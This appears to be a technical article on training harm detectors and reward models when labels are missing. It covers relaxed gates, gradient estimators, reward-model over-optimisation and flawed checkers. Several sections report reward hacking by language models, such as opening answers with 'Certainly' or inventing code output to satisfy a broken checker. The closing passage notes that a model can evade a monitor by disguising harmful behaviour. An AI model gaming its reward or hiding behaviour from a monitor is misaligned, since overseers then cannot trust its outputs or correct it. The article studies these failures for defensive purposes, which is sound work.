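Reading a passed exchange does not add to the harm it may have done, because the user already has the answer. Exploration is more dangerous when the only way to learn a label is to let something happen. If the company's detector blocked all 2,000 exchanges it flags and the company randomly released 5% of them, about 30 users a day would receive harmful answers. A monitor that stops destructive commands might have to let one delete somebody's files. In Manapat's example, Stripe's 5% would include 4,000 real frauds, and he suggests giving the team a budget, such as $10,000 a month, for fraud that it allows on purpose. That works for fraudulent payments because the money can be repaid, but no payment can undo the release of instructions for a weapon. When the harm can't be undone, the team should rely on human review or a closed test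 environment.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* describes a way to train without exploring. For each unlabelled item, the team specifies a range that should contain the chance that it is harmful, and trains the model against a pessimistic value based on that range. The paper proves that each round of retraining then stays within a limited distance of the result with complete labels. The limit depends on the share of items without labels and the width of their ranges. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as training with every label. But 99.8% of the company's exchanges have no label, and if the company knows nothing about them, the range for each runs from 0 to 1 and the limit is too loose to be useful. To narrow those ranges, the company would need evidence about passed exchanges, which it could get by labelling a random sample of them.

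## Hard thresholds and stochastic relaxation

A hard threshold can interfere with training in two ways. It can keep the company from seeing labels for exchanges the detector passed, which random review addresses by labeling some of them. It can also make the loss flat, so that even a correct label doesn't indicate which way to change the score. Stochastic relaxation, which replaces a fixed yes-or-no decision with a probability, repairs the flat loss but doesn't supply the missing labels.

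### A missing label and a missing slope

The bail script scores 0.31, below the threshold of 0.5, so in normal operation it gets no label. Suppose that a reviewer finds it in the random sample and labels it harmful, and that training assigns a penalty of 10 to each miss. Raising the score from 0.31 to 0.32 leaves the penalty at 10, because the detector still lets the exchange through. The slope of the penalty is zero at every score except 0.5, where the penalty drops suddenly and the slope is undefined. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, point out that gradients can never flow through such a decision.

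Most detectors avoid the flat loss because their developers train them on the score instead of the decision and apply the threshold only after training. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a harmful item is minus the natural logarithm of the score. Even a small improvement in the score, from 0.31 to 0.32, lowers this loss from 1.17 to 1.14. A classifier trained this way on a fully labelled collection has neither a flat loss nor missing labels, but it will have the missing-label problem if the company later retrains it only on what it flagged.

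The flat loss appears when a yes-or-no decision, which engineers call a gate, sits inside the system being trained. For example, if a team trains the first stage of a cascade to minimise the whole system's loss, that stage's score affects the loss only by determining whether the second stage runs. Bengio and colleagues wanted gates that switch off large parts of a neural network to save computation.

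| | Smooth loss on the score | Loss depends only on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Label known | Training works normally | Slope missing, and relaxation can help |
| Label unknown | Label missing, and review can help | Both missing, so the team needs both remedies |

### Opening the gate with a probability

Suppose the company adds a gate that decides whether a costlier check examines each exchange. The detector computes a number *z*, which can be anything from very negative to very positive, and the gate opens with probability

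*p* = sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The company could get the same result by adding random noise to *z* and opening the gate whenever the total is above zero, if the noise follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Each decision is still yes or no, but their average over the noise changes smoothly with *z*.

Let an examination cost 0.1 and a miss cost 10, and assume that the examination always recognises harm. For a harmful exchange,

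expected loss = 0.1*p* + 10(1 − *p*).

When *p* rises, this falls at a rate of 9.9. The slope of the sigmoid is *p*(1 − *p*), so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to *z* is

−9.9*p*(1 − *p*).

The gradient is negative, so training raises *z* and the gate opens more often. But the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is tiny when *p* is close to 0 or 1. The last column shows how many updates on this one exchange would raise *p* to 0.5 if each update changed *z* by a tenth of the gradient.

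| Chance of opening, *p* | Gradient | Updates to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.475 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.098 | About 110 |
| 0.000001 | −0.0000099 | About 1,000,000 |

Relaxation gives the loss a nonzero gradient everywhere, but the gradient for the most confident miss is 250,000 times weaker than for the borderline case. This makes the gradient almost useless for the misses that most need correcting.

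### Estimating the gradient when there are many gates

With one gate and both costs known, the company can calculate the gradient exactly, as above. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) says that this is always better where feasible. But 20 gates have more than a million combinations of open and closed, so larger systems estimate the gradient from random draws. An estimate is biased if its average over many draws differs from the true gradient, and it has high variance if single draws differ greatly.

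The table compares four methods on the company's single gate at *p* = 0.5, where the true gradient is −2.475. The temperature, τ, controls how close the relaxed gate is to a yes-or-no decision.

| Method | Average gradient | Standard deviation | Gate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function estimator | −2.475 | 2.5 | Open or closed |
| Concrete relaxation, τ = 1 | −1.65 | 0.7 | Always partly open |
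| Concrete relaxation, τ = 0.1 | −2.45 | 5.9 | Partly open, usually near 0 or 1 |
| Hard-concrete gate, τ = 0.5 | −2.29 | 2.3 | Open, closed or partly open |
| Straight-through estimator | −2.475 | 0 | Open or closed |

The score-function estimator, which *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) also lists as REINFORCE and the likelihood-ratio method, draws a real yes-or-no decision and observes the loss. If *h* is 1 when the gate opens and 0 when it stays closed, the estimate is

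(*h* − *p*) × loss.

At *p* = 0.5, an open gate gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and a closed one gives −0.5 × 10 = −5. The average is exactly −2.475, but neither draw is close to it. Subtracting a constant from the loss, called a baseline, reduces this noise without changing the average. With a baseline of 5.05, both draws give −2.475. The noise is harder to remove in a system with many gates, because all the other gates also affect each gate's estimate. The method has little train–test mismatch, since the gates are fully open or closed in training too. The only change at test time is that a fixed threshold replaces the random draw.

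Maddison and colleagues and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, independently proposed the relaxation known as both the concrete distribution and Gumbel-softmax. For a yes-or-no gate it replaces the decision with a fraction:

*y* = sigmoid((*z* + noise)/τ).

The bail script's score of 0.31 corresponds to *z* = −0.8. If the noise is 0.41, the gate *y* is 40% open at τ = 1 and 2% open at τ = 0.1. Training treats the loss as 0.1*y* + 10(1 − *y*) and differentiates through the whole formula. A high temperature gives steady gradients but for the wrong problem, since the real gate is always fully open or fully closed. A low temperature approximates the real problem better, but most draws then give almost no gradient and a few give a very large one.

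A partly open gate also saves no computation, because the more compute-intensive check still has to run. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) solved this with the hard-concrete gate, which it used to delete unneeded parts of a network during training. The method stretches the range of *y* from 0 to 1 out to −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. At τ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.5, roughly half the draws land on exactly 0 or 1. Those draws have zero slope, so only the others contribute to the gradient. After training, the noise is removed, and the gate is fully closed if sigmoid(*z*) is below about 8%. The bail script's gate would be 27% open. A partly open gate makes sense for a connection in a network, which can carry a weakened signal, but a reviewer either labels an exchange or doesn't. *Unbiased Single-Queried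 Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) makes a similar point about any objective that is defined only for whole decisions.

The straight-through estimator uses the real yes-or-no gate to calculate the loss, then calculates the gradient as if the gate's value had been *p*. It looks perfect in the table only because the company's cost is linear in the gate's value. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, note that the method is unbiased for linear functions and that a refinement called ReinMax is also unbiased for quadratic ones. For other losses, the error can be large enough to reverse the update. *AAC* (2026), a paper on shortest-path searches, gives an example in which training should increase |3*p* − 1|. At *p* = 0.4 the slope is +3. But the hard decision rounds *p* down to 0, where 3*p* − 1 is negative and the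 slope is −3, so the update lowers *p* when it should raise it.

Some theory supports the method. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, shows that in one restricted kind of two-layer network, the method is exactly equivalent to ordinary training on a different, well-behaved loss. *AAC* proves a narrower negative result for its own example, where the updates do not follow the slope of any continuous function that equals the true objective at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1.

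Straight-through gradients can also become very small for confident misses. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026) keeps the factor *p*(1 − *p*) in the gradient, so a gate at *p* = 0.000001 would get −0.0000099, as before. Bengio and colleagues' original version omits the factor and would give −9.9 at any *p*, but this is no longer the gradient of the expected loss.

The methods' rankings vary with the task and the network. Jang and colleagues trained networks with layers of 200 binary units on images of handwritten digits. When the networks predicted the bottom half of a digit from the top, the test loss was 72.0 with the score-function estimator, 58.9 with straight-through and 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax. When they modelled whole digits, the losses were 112.2, 116.0 and 105.0, in the same order, so straight-through was nearly the best on the first task and the worst on the second. Maddison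 and colleagues found that their relaxation generally did worse than more refined score-function methods when the layers were connected by linear functions, and better when they were connected by nonlinear ones.

### Relaxation cannot supply a label

All of these methods need to know the loss, which depends on the label. The company could use 10 in its formula because a reviewer had labelled the bail script harmful. If nobody has read the exchange, the company's records show no loss when the gate stays closed. Training on those records would use an expected loss of 0.1*p*, with a gradient of +0.1*p*(1 − *p*). Because this gradient is positive, training would lower *z* and close the gate further. The records include the cost of examinations but not the loss from misses. Relaxation would give the correct derivative of this incomplete loss, but it cannot supply the label needed to complete it.

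The company could instead credit the gate with 9.9 for every harmful exchange an examination finds, deduct 0.1 for every harmless one, and record zero for everything passed. The score-function estimator then has the correct average, −9.9*p*(1 − *p*), without any labels for passed exchanges. But this works only if the gate opens at random on live traffic, which makes it a form of random review. Random draws made while training on stored data produce no new labels. And if each of the 400 daily misses had a one-in-a-million chance of opening the gate, the company would examine one of them about every seven years.

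A detector can have gradients for its gates and still learn nothing about the faults it misses. *CLOSURE* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for faults in industrial equipment and server clusters that uses both hard-concrete gates and a straight-through estimator. The gates select which sensors help to predict another sensor's readings. The detector trains only on normal data, so it learns to predict normal readings better, but missed faults contribute nothing to the gradient. The researchers use labelled faults only to evaluate the finished detector.

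Better performance can make the shortage of labels worse. Qian (2026) observes in *Removable Defects* that a system that reliably hands over its dangerous cases stops producing the labelled catastrophes its detector needs for training. Those examples then have to come from history, simulation or other systems' failures.

### A minimum chance of review

The company can repair both problems by setting a minimum review probability and training on cross-entropy. Suppose it reviews each exchange with probability

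*q* = max(*p*, 0.02),

and gives each label it obtains a weight of 1/*q*. For a harmful exchange, the cross-entropy loss is −ln *p*, and its gradient with respect to *z* is −(1 − *p*). The exchange is reviewed with probability *q* and then counts 1/*q* times, so the average gradient is

*q* × (1/*q*) × −(1 − *p*) = −(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.000001, this is −0.999999, about 100,000 times as strong as the gradient from the expected cost. At the same step size, *p* would reach 0.5 after about 150 average updates instead of a million.

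Individual gradients vary around this average because only about one such miss in 50 is reviewed. That miss contributes a gradient of about −50, and the other 49 contribute nothing. The next table shows what happens at *p* = 0.000001 if the company adopts only half of the remedy.

| | Expected cost as the loss | Weighted cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Review with probability *p* | Average −0.0000099, one label per million misses | Average −1, as a single −1,000,000 per million misses |
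| Review at least 2% | Average −0.0000099, one label per 50 misses | Average −1, as a single −50 per 50 misses |

The minimum review probability provides labels at a usable rate, and cross-entropy keeps the gradient from fading. The company should apply the minimum only when choosing what to review. If it also replaced *p* with max(*p*, 0.02) inside the loss, the loss would be flat for every score below 2%, and the detector would again be unable to learn from false negatives with those scores.

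This remedy also changes what *p* means. For a harmless exchange, the cross-entropy gradient is +*p*. If a share π of similar exchanges is harmful, the gradients balance when *p* = π, so *p* becomes an estimate of the chance of harm. The company can then set the threshold with a rule by the computer scientist C. K. Chow, cited by Qian, which uses the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a miss. Here, the company would examine an exchange when 10π is greater than 0.1, or when the chance of harm is above 1%. The phone-script category, at 30%, would be well above the threshold.

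Bengio and colleagues proposed a related fix for gates that almost never open. If a gate opens for less than a target share of items, training raises its *z* for all items until the share recovers. This guarantees an average opening rate across items but no minimum for each one, so the company's gate could open for 2% of all traffic and still have almost no chance of opening for a phone script.

### Step-shaped rewards and smooth gates

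Two recent sources describe the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training favours those with higher rewards. *OmniVL-Guard* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to detect forged text, images and video and to mark the forged part. For images, it measures the overlap between the marked area and the true one. A step reward was given only when the overlap reached 60%, so an improvement from 45% to 48% received no reward. The paper compares this with an exponential reward that rises continuously and becomes steeper as the overlap grows.

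Average overlap was 51.08% before reinforcement learning. Training with the step reward raised it only to 51.29%, while the exponential reward raised it to 54.26%. The step's lack of slope probably explains only part of the difference between the two rewards, because the exponential reward also gives extra weight to the best answers. The full system without its special reward curves reached 52.95%.

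Reinforcement learning does not need a reward with a slope because, like the score-function estimator, it can compare sampled answers whose rewards differ. A hard threshold causes trouble when all the sampled answers fall on the same side of it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, explains this for a common method that subtracts a group's average reward from each answer's reward. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every difference is zero and the group has no effect on training. All eight get the same reward less than 1% of the time when each answer has a 50% chance of success, but 92% of the time when each has a 1% chance. In one of Verma's runs, the task was so hard for the model that the reward stayed at zero for all 156 steps.

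Verma also used a smooth gate to stop a search agent from collecting rewards for good habits, such as citing evidence, while its answers got worse. Under the original reward, which added all the components together, accuracy fell from about 27% to 20% between steps 500 and 1,000. The new reward multiplied the points for good habits by *F* × sigmoid(*F*), where *F* measures from 0 to 1 how well the answer matches the correct one. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. A hard gate would have given nothing for an answer that was almost right. Verma warns that if nearly every answer scores zero, the smooth gate also withholds these points, and training cannot improve behaviour that is never rewarded.

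These results are relevant to a safety detector trained on a fully labelled collection, such as a set of known attacks. A smooth reward could help such a detector improve before its decisions change. But Shen and colleagues knew the forged area in every training example, and Verma's programs could check every answer, so neither had one-sided feedback. On the company's live traffic, a smoother reward would not help with the 400 daily misses, because nobody has labelled them.

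### Signs that a relaxed gate is failing

Gates that drift towards 0 or 1 are an early warning, because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) then almost stops them from changing. Bengio and colleagues worried that a gate could close by chance and stay closed for a very long time. Nearly every exchange is harmless and ought to have a *p* near zero, so the company can't judge this from all its traffic. It should track how many of the exchanges that reviewers have labelled harmful have a *p* below, say, 1%. In reinforcement learning, Verma recommends tracking the share of groups whose answers all get the same reward. A high share isn't conclusive, though. Verma almost stopped a run in which 70% of steps showed no reward, but the model was learning steadily from the rest.

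Unstable training can mean that the temperature is too low or fell too early. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, and in one experiment they kept it at or above 0.5. The temperature reaches 0.5 after about 69,000 training steps at the slower of the two rates they tried, and after about 6,900 at the faster one. *HQ-VAE* (2024), on image compression, found that lowering the temperature too fast made the reconstructed images worse. In *CO-BED* (2023), on designing experiments, training was visibly unstable at a temperature of 0.1. *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick* (2023) reports that even with a minimum temperature, the researchers had to cap occasional huge gradients to keep them from ruining training. Maddison and colleagues got good results with fixed temperatures, so lowering the temperature is not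 always necessary.

The most serious sign is a good result that disappears when the hard threshold returns. Suppose training leaves the gate 40% open for all 30 of the day's harmful phone scripts. The relaxed loss treats this as catching 12 of them. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate stays closed for all 30, and the company catches none. Maddison and colleagues saw such a gap in their experiments at high temperatures, where the network had come to rely on values between yes and no. For a yes-or-no gate, they recommend a temperature of at most 1, which keeps the gate's values from clustering in the middle. The company should therefore test every saved version of the detector with the hard threshold, on labelled exchanges that include misses found by random review, and use those results instead of the relaxed loss to choose between versions.

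## Reward models and responses nobody has sampled

A smooth loss can still push training in the wrong direction, because a reward model learns from answers that people have compared and may give far too high a score to an answer unlike any of them. Such errors are more dangerous than a content classifier's misses. A classifier misses something only when a user happens to produce it, whereas training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers it overrates.

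### How comparisons become scores

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one of their examples, a person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person prefers that answer. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score *r*. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a prediction:

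chance that a person prefers A to B = sigmoid(*r*_A − *r*_B).

The loss on each comparison is

−ln sigmoid(*r*_preferred − *r*_other).

If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4, the predicted chance is 69% and the loss is 0.37. The gradient raises the first score and lowers the second. When the gap reaches 2, the chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

The reward model's loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave every loss unchanged, so a high score does not in itself mean that an answer is safe.

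An answer that appears in no comparison adds nothing to the loss, so its score depends entirely on what the reward model has learned from other answers. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Training fits the weights to the differences between the two answers in each pair, so the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair gets no gradient.

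Suppose people compare answers about medicine doses and prefer specific ones to vague ones. Training a reward model on these comparisons raises its weight on specificity to 2. None of the compared answers recommends a dangerous dose, so the weight on dangerous doses stays at its starting value, say zero. A specific, correct answer scores 2, and so does an equally specific, dangerous one. If the dangerous answer is 50% more specific, it scores 3, and the reward model predicts that 73% of people would prefer it to the correct one.

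Real reward models use hundreds or thousands of overlapping features. Comparisons that penalise other medical mistakes might therefore lower the dangerous answer's score too, but the loss does not guarantee it.

### How training finds the misses

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. An answer's quality is the chance that it is acceptable. The reward puts 60% of its weight on quality and 40% on a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

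| Answer | How often the original model gives it | Quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The bad answer is a miss because it has the lowest quality but the highest reward. The reward would still look trustworthy in a test on the original model's answers, where the bad answer is so rare that the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88.

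Training usually maximises the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The best solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/λ).

A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Gans calculates an average quality of 0.743 before training and 0.4 in the limit. The formula also gives the values in between.

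| λ | Share of bad answers | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once the mediocre answers are nearly gone, the only way to raise the reward further is to replace good answers with bad ones. Below a λ of about 0.008, the model is worse than it was before training.

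Rarity gives little protection. The bad answer becomes more common than the good one when λ falls to about 0.006. If the original model gave the bad answer once in a million times instead of twice in a hundred, λ would have to fall to about 0.0015. The answer would be 20,000 times as rare, but optimisation would need to be only about four times as strong. In practice, training can reinforce only the answers it samples, so a short run might never find one this rare. A longer run could approach it gradually, through answers that are each a little more confident than the last.

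The engineers would see the average reward rise in every row. A miss in the company's live traffic has no label, but in this loop the reward model labels the bad answer as the best of the three. Training then uses that label to make the answer more common.

### What researchers have found since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect when others had mostly just observed it. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the small reward models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then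 fell. For best-of-*n*, it followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the small reward model and its data. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β).

Reward models trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, limiting how far the model moved without improving the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result about the penalty might depend on their settings.

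*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it can begin in these methods before the first pass through the training data is complete.

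*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found over-optimisation with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. In a medical test, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%. Verma records a reward of about 0.50 at the point in the search-agent run where accuracy fell to about 20%. Doubling the maximum answer length did not stop the collapse, which Verma attributes to the shape of the reward.

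However, a decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward is wrong by the same amount for every answer, it still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. Other imperfect rewards can produce steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. The outcome depends on whether the reward overrates the answers that optimisation favours.

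Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They prove that

average gain in true quality ≤ σ√(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*))),

where σ is the spread of true quality, *K* the KL divergence allowed, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. The part with *M* is a limit on what anyone can learn from the data. In their model, the comparisons contain no information about responses outside them. Choosing such a response therefore gains nothing on average, however high its score. The best possible policy is to pick the best relevant response from the comparisons, of which there are at most 2*M*, and the quality of the best one grows very slowly with their number.

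If *p* is 1 and *K* is large, the limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only 37%. In experiments over that range, which again used a large reward model in place of people, the highest true score rose with √(ln *M*), as the theory predicts.

The theory treats responses as independent, but a real reward model can learn about one response from similar ones. It also assumes that the team chose the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. A team that keeps comparing its current model's responses breaks the second assumption, so the limit may not apply to that team.

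### Which checker errors spoil training

The automatic checkers that often replace reward models in mathematics and programming also miss some wrong answers and accept them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a perfect checker to see which ones matter. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

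| Planted error | What the model learned to do | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Solve the sums | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Use another format | Delay |
| Rejects every answer in English | Answer in Chinese, or confuse the language detector | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Give approximate answers | Stall |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Begin with that word, then mostly reason correctly | Stall |
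| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Write imitation code and invent its output | Collapse |

In one comparison, Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The two words appear alongside different habits in the model's answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is how much better, on average, answers containing the trigger really are than other answers to the same question. If a trigger is common at the start and its conditional advantage is negative, rewarding it teaches the model to do worse, and training collapses. If the advantage is positive, training usually stalls, because the model gets full reward whether or not it solves the sum. Rare triggers with a negative advantage tended to disappear.

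A checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. The researchers compared a checker that accepted answers somewhat too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but produced worse results, apparently because it kept pushing the model in the same direction. Measuring misses on the original model's answers is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

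These errors were planted, and natural ones can be less harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two test suites for the same simple Python problems. The original suite has about three tests per problem and lets many faulty programs through. The stricter one has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and the analysis before seeing the results. Five pairs of training runs used the same small language model, 250 problems and 400 steps, and the two runs in each pair differed only in which suite gave the reward.

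The leaky suite gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the stricter suite. But when both sets of models were scored with the stricter tests on new problems, the models trained on the stricter suite were ahead by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and did not grow when Zhang extended training to 800 steps.

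Some of these apparent misses were correct programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 and found that about 48% were wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty tests in the stricter suite.

Training seems to have rewarded mistakes that the model was already making, without teaching it to make more of them. The untrained model produced the same kinds of wrong output. Correct and faulty programs that passed earned the same reward, so when a group of attempts contained both, training did not favor the faulty ones. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed had failed the stricter tests, so training did favor faulty programs there, but the errors still did not become more common.

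The two studies are consistent if what matters is whether a single habit earns reward on every problem. Opening with "Certainly" earned a reward on every sum, while a faulty program that passes three weak tests works only on its own problem. A learned reward model is probably closer to the first case, since a confident tone could raise the score of an answer to almost any question. Zhang's result covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training, and a larger model might find a habit that works on many weak tests.

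Zhang also offers a precaution that takes little compute. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem and counted how many passed the leaky tests but failed the stricter ones. These counts predicted which problems would later reward errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A team can also deliberately search for exploitable inputs, a practice engineers call fuzzing.

### Labelling what the model now produces

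The most direct remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the chatbot changes. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, describe the usual loop:

1. Fit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
2. Train the chatbot to score highly on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.
3. Sample new pairs of answers from the updated chatbot, have people compare them, and add the results to the data.

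In Gans's example, only about 20 of 1,000 random pairs from the original model would contain both the good answer and the bad one. After training at λ = 0.01, the bad answer makes up 23% of the output, so about 356 pairs in 1,000 would contain both. Training has made the miss common and therefore easy to find, provided that people compare the new answers. Their labels would then push the bad answer's score below the good one's.

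This works because people see a sample of whatever the chatbot now produces, including answers that the reward model rates highly. It fails if they share the reward model's mistake. For example, if a confident tone persuades them that a dangerous dose is correct, their fresh comparisons will confirm the mistake. The next round of training may also produce answers that the reward model misjudges in a different way, so the team has to keep labelling for as long as it keeps training.

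Repeated retraining is expensive, so some researchers have looked for substitutes. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, note that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the chatbot's answers change. Their method feeds the chatbot's internal signals into the reward model and updates a small part of it at every step, without new human labels. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. This raised the chatbot's win rate on a dialogue benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points.

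However, the method has no outside evidence about misses. With Gans's three answers, it would pair the bad answer, scored 0.64, with the mediocre one, scored 0.48, and train the reward model to prefer the bad one even more strongly.

Occasional correct labels can help a lot, but they may leave the false negative in place. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker on one step in ten, training that had previously stalled was only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. So if accuracy recovered after the company added fresh labels, it could not conclude that its reward model had stopped overrating the trigger.

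### Why penalties avoid the unknown and bonuses visit it

A team can also estimate where its reward model is unreliable, for example by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their scores disagree. Suppose five reward models score two of Gans's answers as follows, with disagreement measured by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Average score | Disagreement | Average minus disagreement | Average plus disagreement |
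|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Bad | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

An uncertainty penalty subtracts the disagreement from the score, so the good answer scores higher and training moves away from the bad one. An exploration bonus adds the disagreement instead, so the chatbot tries the bad answer more often. People then compare that answer with others, and their labels correct its score.

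The penalty prevents some of the harm from misses without revealing them. If the chatbot avoids answers that the reward model is uncertain about, people rarely see those answers and the reward model remains uncertain. An excellent but unfamiliar answer will keep its low score for the same reason, making it a hidden false alarm. The bonus reveals both kinds of mistake, but only if people label the results. Without new labels, the bonus would be worse than doing nothing, because it would raise the reward for the answers that the reward model is most uncertain about.

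A team should therefore use a penalty when a chatbot is about to serve users, and a bonus only while people are labelling its answers in a closed test environment.

Some research supports penalties. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles and pessimistic scores can reduce over-optimisation. They also cite a proof that a model trained on ordinary reward estimates can fail where one trained on pessimistic estimates succeeds, if the data cover the right answers. But Eisenstein and colleagues say in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

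One likely reason is that reward models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistakes. If the disagreement among all five about the bad answer were only 0.01, that answer would still score 0.63 after the penalty and beat the good one. The company's two detectors had the same weakness, since comparing their results could not reveal the 300 exchanges that both had missed.

Bonuses can fail in a less obvious way. Measuring uncertainty directly is expensive for large language models, so several methods instead add a term to the reward model's own training. The reward model then minimises

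comparison loss − κ × bonus,

where κ sets the strength of the bonus. In these methods, the bonus is the highest value that any chatbot could achieve on the training objective, including its penalty for moving away from the original. The idea was that this would lead the reward model to give generous scores to answers nobody had tried.

Li and colleagues prove that, with the usual KL penalty, reward models trained with and without the bonus lead to the same set of chatbots. One way to see why is that a reward model can increase the bonus by adding the same amount to every score for a prompt, which changes neither the comparison loss nor the trained chatbot. With several other measures of distance from the original model, the result is worse, because the bonus most strongly favours answers that model already gives often, which people's comparisons already cover best. The best chatbot under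 the objective stays close to the original to avoid the penalty, so raising the scores of these common answers increases the bonus most.

Their own version, the General Exploratory Bonus, adjusts the reward so that it more strongly encourages answers the original model was less likely to give. They report that it generally performed better than relying on chance variation in the chatbot's answers, and that it produced more answers that the original model rarely gave.

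Rarity is only a rough substitute for uncertainty, though. The original model rarely produces gibberish, but a reward model may already score gibberish correctly, so labelling more of it would teach the team little. The company could check whether a bonus is working by counting how many new labels contradict the reward model's prediction, and how many of those are for kinds of answers it had not seen before.

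### Training against a monitor's verdict

Developers may be tempted to use a monitor as part of the reward, subtracting points whenever it flags an answer. The model can then avoid the penalty either by stopping the harmful behaviour or by continuing it in a form the monitor does not flag.

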